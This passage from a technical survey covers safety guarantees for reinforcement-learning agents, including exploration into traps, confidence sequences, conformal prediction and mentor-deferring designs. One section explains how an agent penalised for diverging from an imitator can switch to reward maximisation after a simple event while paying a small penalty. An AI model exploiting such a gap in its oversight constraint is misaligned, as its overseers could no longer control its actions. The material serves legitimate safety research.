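### Why such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to all environments with computable probabilities. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action makes the value approach its maximum of 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive nearly the maximum for most of its horizon.

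Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only six times in such a situation. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly up to the seventh trial and then gives the maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would never make the seventh trial, so its value would stay well below the optimum. Since the agent has to be optimal there too, it must make the seventh trial. The same argument rules out stopping after any other finite number of trials.

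Suppose that one of these courses of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time. After 10,000 separate trials, the chance that the agent still exists is at most about 1 in 22,000, and it tends to zero as the trials continue. By the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent is destroyed". They count an agent that has lost every means of destroying itself as incapacitated, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. They prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the opportunities make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

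"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the second outcome, because an agent that had made its surroundings permanently safe would also satisfy the definition. Cohen and colleagues themselves would not apply the word to a chess program that cannot destroy itself. The theorem is also a limit result that doesn't specify when the disaster happens, so an agent could be cautious for a billion years and still meet the criterion. But a guarantee that holds only in the limit is not reassuring if the agent has to go through every accessible danger to obtain it.

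The argument depends on the size of the class. The agent has to make the seventh trial only because it does not rule out any computable environment, including those that reward absurd behaviour. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out.

### When mistakes can be undone

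If every mistake is reversible, an agent can explore thoroughly without being reckless. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores by drawing one model at random from the posterior. The agent follows the best policy for that model over a horizon long enough that later rewards hardly count, then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues report in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that for any countable class containing the true environment, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value tends to zero.

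Roughly, models that overestimate reward lose weight when the agent acts on them and earns less than they predict. Models that underestimate reward lose weight when the agent draws a better model and earns more than the underestimate. The true model's weight does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing good models.

Whether the agent also does well over its whole life depends on the environment. Its regret after m steps is the expected reward it has lost by not following the best policy from the start. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step tends to zero. In the room with one door, regret can grow by half a unit per step forever, so no agent has sublinear regret in both worlds. Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. This means that if one agent behaves as badly as possible until time t, another behaves optimally, and both act optimally from then on, the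 difference in their expected values tends to zero as t grows. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret under this assumption and mild conditions on the discount weights.

Recoverability depends on how far ahead the agent looks, so even a temporary setback can violate it. Suppose a mistake locks the agent out of a reward of 1 per step for 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry 88 per cent of the remaining value, however old the agent is, so the assumption fails. Leike instead weights the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t, so the horizon grows with the agent's age. At step one million, the same 20 steps carry only about one per cent of the remaining value, and the share continues to shrink.

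A similar condition is enough for the Bayes-optimal agent. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without limit and all its models are finite-state Markov decision processes in which it can always return to any state. If its horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap it in suboptimal behavior.

None of these results gives a numerical guarantee for a particular time. Leike and colleagues note that an agent could waste any finite stretch of time and still be optimal by either criterion. They think finite-time guarantees are probably impossible without further assumptions.

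Without recoverability, Thompson sampling can be worse than doing nothing. In the room example, if the garden has a weight of only 0.01, going through the door has an expected reward of 0.01 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays. A Thompson sampler picks the garden model on average once in every hundred draws, and nothing it sees in the room changes the weights. After 459 draws, the chance that it has gone through the door is 99 per cent. If it has, and the door leads to the cell, it is stuck there.

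Thorough exploration can be wasteful even without traps. In one of Leike's examples, a known option gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other options gives exactly 1, and the rest give 0. If n is 1,000 and the known option gives 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent with a short enough horizon keeps taking the known option. Over 1,000 steps, it gets 10 less reward than it would have by always taking the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 500 options before it finds the best one, so it gets about 500 less.

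For this reason, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. In the room, that decision is right if the garden is as unlikely as the agent's weights imply. But an agent with a dogmatic prior stays in the room for the same formal reason, and its forecasts of what it observes can be just as accurate. An outside observer therefore can't tell justified caution from dogma by checking those forecasts. The observer needs information about the door from another source, and Cohen and colleagues propose to get it from a mentor who does the exploring.

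## Finite-sample guarantees for restricted classes of models

A decision maker who gives up the class of all computable models can get guarantees with usable numbers in them. In exchange, they must assume more about the source or accept a weaker guarantee. Before relying on a forecast at time t, they need:

1. an error level and a confidence level that they can compute from known quantities
2. validity at every time, including a time they choose after seeing the data
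3. coverage of every action they are considering
4. a statement of what happens if no model in the class is true
5. an error small enough for the stakes.

A prediction error of a few percentage points rarely matters when deciding whether to take the umbrella, where the critical chance is one eighth. It is far too large when deciding whether to guard against a disaster that costs a million, where the critical chance is one in a million.

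### A finite class with equal weights

With N equally weighted models, the bound ln(1/w_μ) on total expected squared error becomes ln N, which is 6.9 for a thousand models and 13.8 for a million. In a binary sequence, the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is then at most 345 or 691, respectively. The decision maker can compute these bounds from N, but can't tell from them whether today's forecast is one of the bad ones.

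A betting argument gives the decision maker a rule for discarding models. For each model μ, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each symbol at odds that are fair under μ, dividing the money among the symbols in proportion to the mixture's forecasts. After the data x, the gambler has ξ(x)/μ(x) dollars. If μ is true, the chance that this wealth ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces this result, Ville's inequality, to the mathematician Jean Ville. If the decision maker discards a model once the gambler's wealth exceeds 1/δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ they never discard the true one. In that case, the true chance of the next symbol lies within the range of the remaining models' forecasts at every step. The test takes hardly any extra calculation because, by Bayes' rule, the gambler's wealth equals the model's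 prior weight divided by its current weight.

In the small example with three models, ten 1s in a row reduce the weight of the fair coin, model B, by a factor of 123. At 99 per cent confidence, the decision maker discards models A and B and keeps only C, under which a 0 is impossible. At 99.9 per cent, B stays, and the chance of a 0 may still be one half. If a 0 is the disaster, with a loss of a million, δ has to be about one in a million, and the decision maker can discard B only after 23 ones in a row.

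The test may reveal that no model in the class is true. For example, a 0 after ten 1s would refute C as well, leaving no model. The decision maker would then know that either the class is wrong or an event with a chance of at most one per cent has happened. But if a source prints a thousand 1s and then only 0s, the test cannot rule out C until the source switches.

One guarantee holds even if no model in the class is true. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) measures forecasts by the number of bits needed to encode the data with them, as MDL does. On every sequence, a mixture of N models needs at most log₂ N bits more than the best model in the class, or about 10 bits for a thousand models. If the best model changes over time, a mixture over sequences of models needs at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) extra bits, where m is the number of changes in n symbols. For a thousand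 models and three changes in a million symbols, this is about 120 bits. If the best model is poor, the mixture can be poor too. Hutter adds that the bound of ln N on squared error also holds if the truth is a weighted average of models in the class.

### Sources with a short memory

A finite list of models is too coarse for a coin whose bias could be any number from 0 to 1. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator mixes over all biases and, after a zeros and b ones, predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). On every binary sequence of n symbols, it needs at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best fixed bias, which is about 6 bits for a thousand symbols and 11 for a million. This excess grows with n because more data can distinguish finer differences between biases. If the data are coin tosses, the 11-bit bound implies that, on average, at most about 380 of the million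 forecasts differ from the true probability by more than 0.1.

Context-tree weighting applies the same estimator to sources in which the next symbol depends on at most D earlier ones. A tree divides the possible histories into contexts, such as "the last symbol was 1", "the last two were 10" and "the last two were 00", and each context has its own probability that the next symbol is 1. For binary sequences with D = 5, there are 458,330 such trees, and the algorithm averages over all of them recursively. At each context, it gives half the weight to using a single probability and half to splitting the context by one more past symbol. This takes only D + 1 updates per symbol, so unlike M, the forecast can be computed exactly and quickly.

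For a tree with s contexts whose structure takes Γ bits to describe, the extra cost over n symbols is at most

Γ + s(½ log₂(n/s) + 1) bits

once n is at least s. The tree with three contexts has a structure of 5 bits when D is 3, so a million symbols cost at most 35.5 extra bits. Someone who knows only that the memory is at most three symbols can use the largest tree, with eight contexts, and gets 83 bits. That figure contains nothing unknown. It allows an expected 2,900 or so forecasts off by more than 0.1, again without dates.

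Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, extends the bound to any finite alphabet and proves that it is essentially the best any method can achieve. With m symbols, s contexts and n observations, the main term of the bound is ½ s(m − 1) ln n nats. For four symbols and a million observations, this is about 207 nats with ten contexts and about 21,000 with all 1,024 contexts of length five.

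These bounds also compare the forecaster with the best short-memory model when the source has a longer memory. Suppose a source tosses a coin ten times, prints the results, prints them again in the same order, and then starts over with ten new tosses. A tree of depth 5 uses only the last five symbols, so its forecasts stay near one half, even though half of the symbols are exact copies of those ten steps earlier.

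### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates it every day and stops when it looks favourable can be wrong much more often than 5 per cent of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95 per cent probability, all contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that because this probability covers all times t together, the analyst may use the data to decide when to stop.

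One simple construction divides the permitted error probability α among all times. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) uses α_t = 6α/(π²t²), which sums to α. For independent observations between 0 and 1 with the same mean, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval of

average ± √( ln(2/α_t) / 2t )

At t = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a single time chosen in advance. If it rained on a quarter of 1,000 days, the lower limit is 15.5 per cent. Taking the umbrella is the better choice above 12.5 per cent, so the decision is settled under these assumptions.

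Rare disasters need a sharper method. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) applies Ville's inequality to the wealth of a gambler who bets using the Krichevsky-Trofimov forecasts. If n days pass without a disaster, this method gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the daily chance of about (3 + ½ ln(πn))/n. The limit is still about 1 in 95,000 after a million days, and it falls below one in a million only after 11.7 million days, or 32,000 years. The Krichevsky-Trofimov forecast falls below one in a million after half a million days. If a precaution is worth taking only when the daily chance exceeds one in a million, someone who acts on the forecast will skip it between those dates, although the data are still consistent with a chance above that level.

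*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) applies the same method to vectors, which can represent the frequencies of all the symbols in a finite alphabet. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs confidence sequences for comparing several options. These sequences assume bounded observations but no family of models. They remain valid when earlier results determine which option to test next, but they cover only the tested options.

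Dependence over time is harder to handle. If the chance of an event changes, some confidence sequences still cover the average of the chances so far, but the decision depends on today's chance. If the chance is zero for 900 days and then 10 per cent for the next 100, the average is 1 per cent while today's chance is 10 per cent. *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* (2026) describes recent confidence sequences for the means of dependent series, but reports that methods for more complicated quantities under general weak dependence are largely undeveloped. Some limits also apply to every method. According to *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026), an opponent who chooses the data adaptively can keep the observed distribution away from the target at some threshold forever.

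### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any forecasting method into one that outputs a set of outcomes. It gives each past outcome a score, such as its distance from the forecast. A possible new outcome belongs to the set if more than a fraction α of all the scores, including its own, are at least as high as its score. With 99 earlier days of rainfall forecasts and α = 0.1, this means at least ten earlier scores must be as high. If the tenth-largest error was 4 mm, the set for tomorrow is the forecast plus or minus 4 mm.

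If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable, the prediction set contains the actual outcome with probability at least 1 − α at each time t, whatever the forecasting method. Exchangeability excludes seasons, trends and opponents who react. The probability is an average over possible past data. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, also quote a bound for the coverage given the actual past, which is the probability that the set contains the outcome once the past data are fixed. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the expected deviation of this coverage from 1 − α is at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t. The bound is 0.060 at t = 100 and 0.017 at t = 1,000.

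The guarantee also averages over different kinds of day. If storms come on one day in ten, a set with 90 per cent coverage may be wrong in every storm, as long as it is right on all other days. A smaller α doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters, because with α at one in a million, the set contains every possible outcome until there are a million observations.

Online variants of conformal prediction do not assume exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference raises the score threshold by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a success. If the scores and the first threshold lie between 0 and B, the number of misses in T steps differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η, on every sequence. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, there are between 79 and 121 misses in 1,000 steps.

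A coverage guarantee limits how often the prediction sets fail, but not when they fail. A forecaster can achieve 90 per cent coverage without using the data, by including every outcome on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore measure how far each day's coverage, given the past, is from the target. They assume independent data whose distribution may drift or jump, and their method replaces old scores when it detects a change. A coverage guarantee is also of little use if the sets are too large to guide a decision. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) present methods designed to achieve coverage with small sets when the forecaster doesn't see every outcome.

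Gui and colleagues prove that protection against every sequence can make daily coverage worse on well-behaved data. If a forecaster knows the distribution and has exactly 90 per cent coverage each day, the number of misses over 10,000 days still varies randomly around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that must always keep the deviation below 21 has to change sets that were already right. If the rule may deviate by up to a constant times T^(1−β) over T days, the smallest achievable total error in daily coverage is of order √T for β up to one half, and T^β above that. So a forecaster can have some protection against arbitrary data without a slower rate on independent data, but under the tightest constraint, β = 1, the average daily error doesn't shrink as T grows.

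### Prediction with expert advice

Methods for prediction with expert advice also assume no true distribution. The learner follows one of N experts at each step, and regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert. The exponential weights algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) and picks an expert at random in proportion to the weights. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the standard bound on its expected regret over n steps with losses between 0 and 1:

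√( (n/2) ln N )

For a thousand experts, the bound is 186 over 10,000 steps and 1,860 over a million, so the average per step falls from 0.019 to 0.0019. This bound requires knowing the number of steps in advance. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) gives a bound without that requirement, 4√(n ln N), which is about 10,500 over a million steps.

If every expert loses 0.5 per step, a learner with no regret does too. The regret bound also scales with the largest possible loss, so if a disaster can cause a loss of a million, the bound over a million steps rises to 1.86 billion. Poland and Zeugmann use all programs as experts, give shorter ones more weight, and put a time limit on each to make the method computable. They expect it to predict worse than a Bayesian mixture when accurate probabilities are available.

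The bound assumes that the learner sees what every expert would have lost. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts an investor, who can see the prices of all stocks, with a doctor, who sees only the result of the treatment given and so has to try a treatment to learn about it.

If the environment reacts to the player's actions, a policy can have zero regret and still be bad. Poland and Zeugmann's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the player's last move. Suppose the player loses 0.4 when both cooperate, 0.8 when both defect, 0 when only the player defects and 1 when only the opponent does. With the opponent's moves held fixed, defecting is always better, so a player who always defects has no regret. But this player loses 0.8 in almost every round, while one who always cooperates loses 0.4. Poland and Zeugmann suggest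 following each selected expert for several steps, so that the opponent's reaction affects the expert's measured loss. In their construction, the number of steps grows very slowly and is only five after a million selections.

### Counting an agent's mistakes

For the active setting, *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) counts the steps at which an agent's value is more than ε below the best value attainable from its current history. The sample complexity is an upper bound on this count that holds with probability 1 − δ in every environment of the class. Value is the total discounted reward, which ranges from 0 to 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

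The algorithm MERL keeps a list of plausible models. At each step, it considers the policies that are optimal in these models and finds the one whose predicted value differs most between two models. If the difference exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for a fixed period and compares the reward with both predictions. It discards a model whose accumulated errors become too large to be due to chance. Otherwise, MERL follows the optimal policy of one of the models. In a general environment no history ever repeats, so the agent can't estimate the chance of each event by counting. MERL therefore tests predictions of reward instead.

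For N environments, the sample complexity is at most of order

N / (ε²(1−γ)³) × ln²( N / (δε(1−γ)) )

up to smaller logarithmic factors. For ten environments with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 74 trillion steps. Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order N/(ε²(1−γ)³) × ln(1/δ), which is about 120,000 in this case without its constant. The true requirement may therefore be far below the guarantee, but it still grows in proportion to N. In the lower-bound example, each environment has a different best action, and the agent has to test the actions one by one. Going from a thousand models to a million doubles the passive bound of ln N but multiplies the active one by at least a thousand.

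An infinite class can have a uniform bound if it is compact. The distance between two environments is the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. Finitely many balls of radius ε cover a compact class, and the number of balls replaces N in the bound, at an accuracy of 2ε. For instance, suppose one lever always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with an unknown, constant chance. With γ = 0.9, changing that chance by 0.1 changes the value of any policy by at most 1, so five balls of radius 1 cover the class.

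The class of all computable environments is not compact and has no uniform bound, by an argument similar to Lattimore and Hutter's against strong asymptotic optimality. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives nothing until some unknown date, after which five presses in a row unlock a reward of 1 at every later step. After that date, starting the five presses has a value of 5.9, compared with 5 for the safe button, so an agent with a uniform bound for ε = 0.5 would have to try them in every sufficiently long period. If the second button never gives a reward, the agent loses about 2 in value on each attempt, and so falls short infinitely often. Two of these environments with dates 100 steps apart differ in value by about 5.9 for an agent that starts pressing at the earlier date, so no finite number of small balls can cover them all.

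Like asymptotic optimality, the count does not penalize an agent for staying in a trap once it is there. In the room with one door, the two models disagree by 10 about the value of going through, so MERL goes through to find out which is right. If the cell is behind the door, the count rises by only one. Lattimore and colleagues concede that in some classes, the agent with the lowest count would go straight into a trap. They blame the criterion, since MERL does not seek out traps to lower its count, but the bound still offers no protection against traps.

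The table compares the guarantees with the five requirements. "Passive only" means that the guarantee covers all actions if they don't influence the data.

| Guarantee | Computable numbers | Valid at a time chosen from the data | Actions covered | If no model is true | Disaster with a critical chance of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class with betting test | Yes | Yes | Passive only | Encoding stays close to the best model; the test may not reveal the error | 23 ones in a row in the small example |
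| Context-tree weighting | Yes, if the maximum memory is known | No, limits totals | Passive only | Encoding stays close to the best short-memory model | No useful limit for one day |
| Confidence sequence for a mean | Yes | Yes | Tested options | Needs no model family, but a changing chance can mislead | 11.7 million days without a disaster |
| Split conformal prediction | Yes | No, only at times fixed in advance | Passive only | Valid if the data are exchangeable | Every outcome stays in the set until a million observations |
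| Adaptive conformal inference | Yes | No, limits long-run misses | Passive only | Valid on every sequence | No useful limit for one day |
| Expert advice | Yes | No, limits total regret | Passive only | Valid on every sequence | Regret grows with the largest loss |
| MERL | Yes | No, limits the number of bad steps | All, but learning may require entering a trap | No guarantee | No protection from a first disaster |

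## Finite-time safety theorems for agents that can defer to a mentor

An agent on its own can't learn what an untried action does without risking a trap. Several designs therefore give the agent a mentor who knows enough to avoid the traps, which makes it possible to prove bounds on the agent's behavior at every finite time. These bounds depend heavily on how reliable the mentor is, and some are too large to be useful in practice.

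### Why nobody can promise safety with probability 1

Michael Cohen, who helped prove that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, also wrote *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about a hypothetical agent that correctly learns human values from its observations. The right observations could make such an agent believe almost anything about human values, so some finite sequence would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory and could by chance write exactly that sequence, so the agent is not safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1.

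If 1,000 particular bits have to flip, and each flips independently with probability one in a billion, the probability that they all flip is 10^(−9,000). Cohen says he is willing to take this risk. He also thinks the agent is still safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner can allow for. He asks whether researchers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

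If each of a finite number of independent flips has a positive probability, the probability that they all happen is also positive. This answers one commenter's objection that an event can be possible and still have probability zero, such as drawing exactly 1 from a continuous range between 0 and 1. The commenter argued more convincingly that an agent with more data would probably need more contrary data to change its predictions, so the danger may shrink over time.

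Other commenters suggested goals that a chance of 10^(−9,000) does not rule out. One was faster convergence. Another was a "probably approximately correct" bound, which guarantees that by a stated time T, the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The commenter who proposed it expected such bounds to exist for finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and where the next state depends only on the current state and action, but expected nothing better than asymptotic optimality in general environments. Vanessa Kosoy replied that an agent can already get more than asymptotic safety if it can delegate decisions.

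### Delegating to a mentor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with an agent that can press one of two buttons. In one world, button A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and button B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both worlds on its own, because it has to press a button before it has any evidence about which world it is in.

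Kosoy lets the agent hand over any single step to a mentor. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value, and that in every state it has a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling and discards every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, the agent delegates to the mentor.

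With the two buttons, a single delegation is enough. Suppose the agent draws the world where A is safe and so would press A. The mentor would never press A in the other world, so the agent delegates. If the mentor presses A, that rules out the other world, and the agent can press A by itself from then on.

The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. In a problem without traps, even a mentor who acts at random satisfies both assumptions if ε is small enough. The agent learns to do much better than this mentor.

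As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent only takes actions that the mentor might take, so it can't enter a trap. If each of the N hypotheses is equally likely to be true, the chance that the agent ever discards the true one is at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and a permitted risk of one in a million, η has to be about 1.1 × 10^(−7).

A lower threshold requires more delegations to the mentor. Each delegation gives the agent information of at least order ηε, and its initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). For ε = 0.1, this bound is about 200 million times a constant.

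Kosoy also proves a bound on discounted regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the designer chooses η and the time between draws to suit the discount factor γ, the bound is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). Making the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), 16 times longer therefore halves the bound on regret and doubles the limit on delegations. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, and Kosoy's parameter for the loss from recoverable mistakes set to 1, the bound on regret falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds about 550 billion steps, leaving out the unknown constant.

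Kosoy has proved this only for finite Markov decision processes, and the designer has to choose the horizon in advance. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy proposed allowing environments where the mentor's path never gets too far from the optimal one, with distance measured by the time it takes to return. Another commenter objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences. Even if that is true, a single exception could be a disaster.

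### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows any countable class of environments. The agent collects its most probable world models until their total posterior weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

In the room with one door, suppose the garden model has a weight of 0.6 and β is 0.95, so the agent considers both models. Going through the door has a worst-case value of 0 and staying has a value of 0.5, so the agent stays. An agent that maximised expected reward would go through.

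At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors. It asks the mentor when the modelled mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to go through the door or to stay, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. It then asks with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 7.5 per cent, at each step. The agent gets its information about the door only from the mentor, who goes through if they know there is a garden and stays if they know there is a cell. If the mentor stays, the agent stops asking.

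The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within computing limits that depend on the model class. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w_μ)

the agent never, in its whole life, takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Only the mentor can do so. The designer doesn't need to know how to describe E.

The proof uses a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The constant c_E is the copy's prior weight divided by that of the true environment. Until E happens, both predict the same percepts, so this ratio never changes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true environment's weight ever falls by a factor of k is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the copy therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing E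 then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. (The dogmatic prior relies on similar copies, but it uses them to keep an agent on an arbitrary policy.)

The required pessimism can be extreme. If c_E is 2^(−20), the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−100), and the permitted risk is 1%, β must be within about 7.5 × 10^(−39) of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, so that the true environment gains weight. If its weight gets close to 1, β only has to be within about 10^(−8) of 1.

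In the limit, the agent provably does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking the mentor tends to zero, but the proofs give no rates for either result. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", with a reward of 1, and "tails", with a reward of ½. The agent eventually picks heads more than half of the time, however close β is to 1.

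This example also shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen, but with the agent it happens with probability 1. A sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly doesn't complete E, so the mentor must complete it by tossing heads after the agent's choices have almost convinced the observer. A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone may therefore cause one from a position the agent created.

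### Imitating the mentor

An agent can also ignore reward and just imitate the mentor. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) keeps a posterior over models of the mentor and considers only the most probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with probability 0.2.

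If an event would be unlikely with the mentor in charge, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge, even though nothing ever resets after a mistake. The chance that the imitator asks the mentor for help tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a simulated travel agency, where clients leave for good once there is strong evidence that their restaurant recommendations come from the wrong distribution. With about half a million models of the mentor, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. About 12,300 of these steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of recommendations, and no client left. The problem is small and fits the assumptions exactly, because the true mentor is one of the models.

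Imitation is less safe if the imitator never asks the mentor and a reward-maximising agent builds on its predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that are penalised for diverging from an imitator, which is a predictive model of trusted behaviour. Language models are commonly trained this way. The penalty is the relative entropy between the agent's policy and the imitator's. Suppose the mentor never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a one-in-a-million chance at each step. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet has a 63 per cent chance of taking the action at least once in a million steps.

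A universal imitator makes this much worse. For each model of the mentor, it includes another that behaves identically until some simple event E first happens, and then maximises reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two models. If the switch takes 50 bits to describe, an agent that maximises reward for the rest of its life after E incurs a total penalty of at most about 50 bits, however carefully the real mentor behaves.

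More training data hardly helps. It helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also trained a language model in this way, and its behaviour was bad but not catastrophic, and consistent with the theory. They propose using the imitator that asks for help, but no practical version exists to test.

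### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent cautious by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal mixture includes worlds that give rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. An agent that has always received good rewards then sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs".

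In the room with one door, suppose the garden has a weight of 0.6, and another world, where the door leads to a reward of −L forever, has a weight of one in 100,000. If L = 2^20, about a million, that world lowers the expected value of going through the door from 0.6 to about −9.9. An agent that maximises expected value therefore stays in the room, even without a separate rule for pessimism.

Most of the time, an optimiser that maximises expected value under the mixture picks the actions. It yields to a mentor for one step whenever the highest value it expects is −1 or lower. The agent also explores by following a mentor, which it picks at random if there are several. At step t, it starts such a stretch with probability t^(−1/3), and the stretch lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. For γ = 0.99, these stretches take up a large share of the agent's time for a very long while:

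| Step | Chance of starting a stretch | Length of a stretch | Share of time with a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

Exploration lets the agent learn how much the mentors' policies are worth. Ebtekar and Cohen describe their result as a regret bound of order T^(2/3+ε), but it counts steps rather than adding up lost reward. For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The comparison starts from the agent's current history and leaves out mentors that the agent almost never picks.

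They also give an explicit bound on the sum of the squared gaps in value, which shows how long this may take. No gap can exceed 1, so the sum over T steps cannot exceed T. With a single mentor, L = 2^20, γ = 0.99 and an environment with a 100-bit description, the bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10^43 steps. Until then, it gives no information about how well the agent performs.

### How often the optimiser yields

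The optimiser expects a value of −1 or lower only if it gives negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged over future steps with the discount weights. If the true environment never gives a negative reward, all such probabilities are false alarms. By the lemma on false alarms, their expected total over the agent's life is at most ln(1/w_μ) times the average horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Each deferral uses up at least 1/L of this total, so the expected number of safety deferrals is at most

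(L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w_μ)

This number is finite, so the optimiser eventually stops yielding for safety. But the number grows in proportion to L, which the safety theorem requires to be large.

### Why the optimiser never causes a simple event first

Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by its stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment. The program "halt when the agent first goes through the door" is short, so that moment has low stopping complexity and counts as novel. Most moments in an ordinary week need a much longer program. If an event E happens for the nth time, the stopping complexity of that moment is at most K(E) + K(n), up to a constant, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E.

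For every program that halts at the current moment, the mixture includes worlds that match the history so far but give a reward of −L forever from then on. The data can't refute these worlds in advance. Their share of the weight is at least about 2^(−length of the program), up to a factor that depends on the universal machine. With L = 2^20, a share of two in a million is enough to make the optimiser yield. Even if every other world gave the maximum reward of 1, the expected value would be at most

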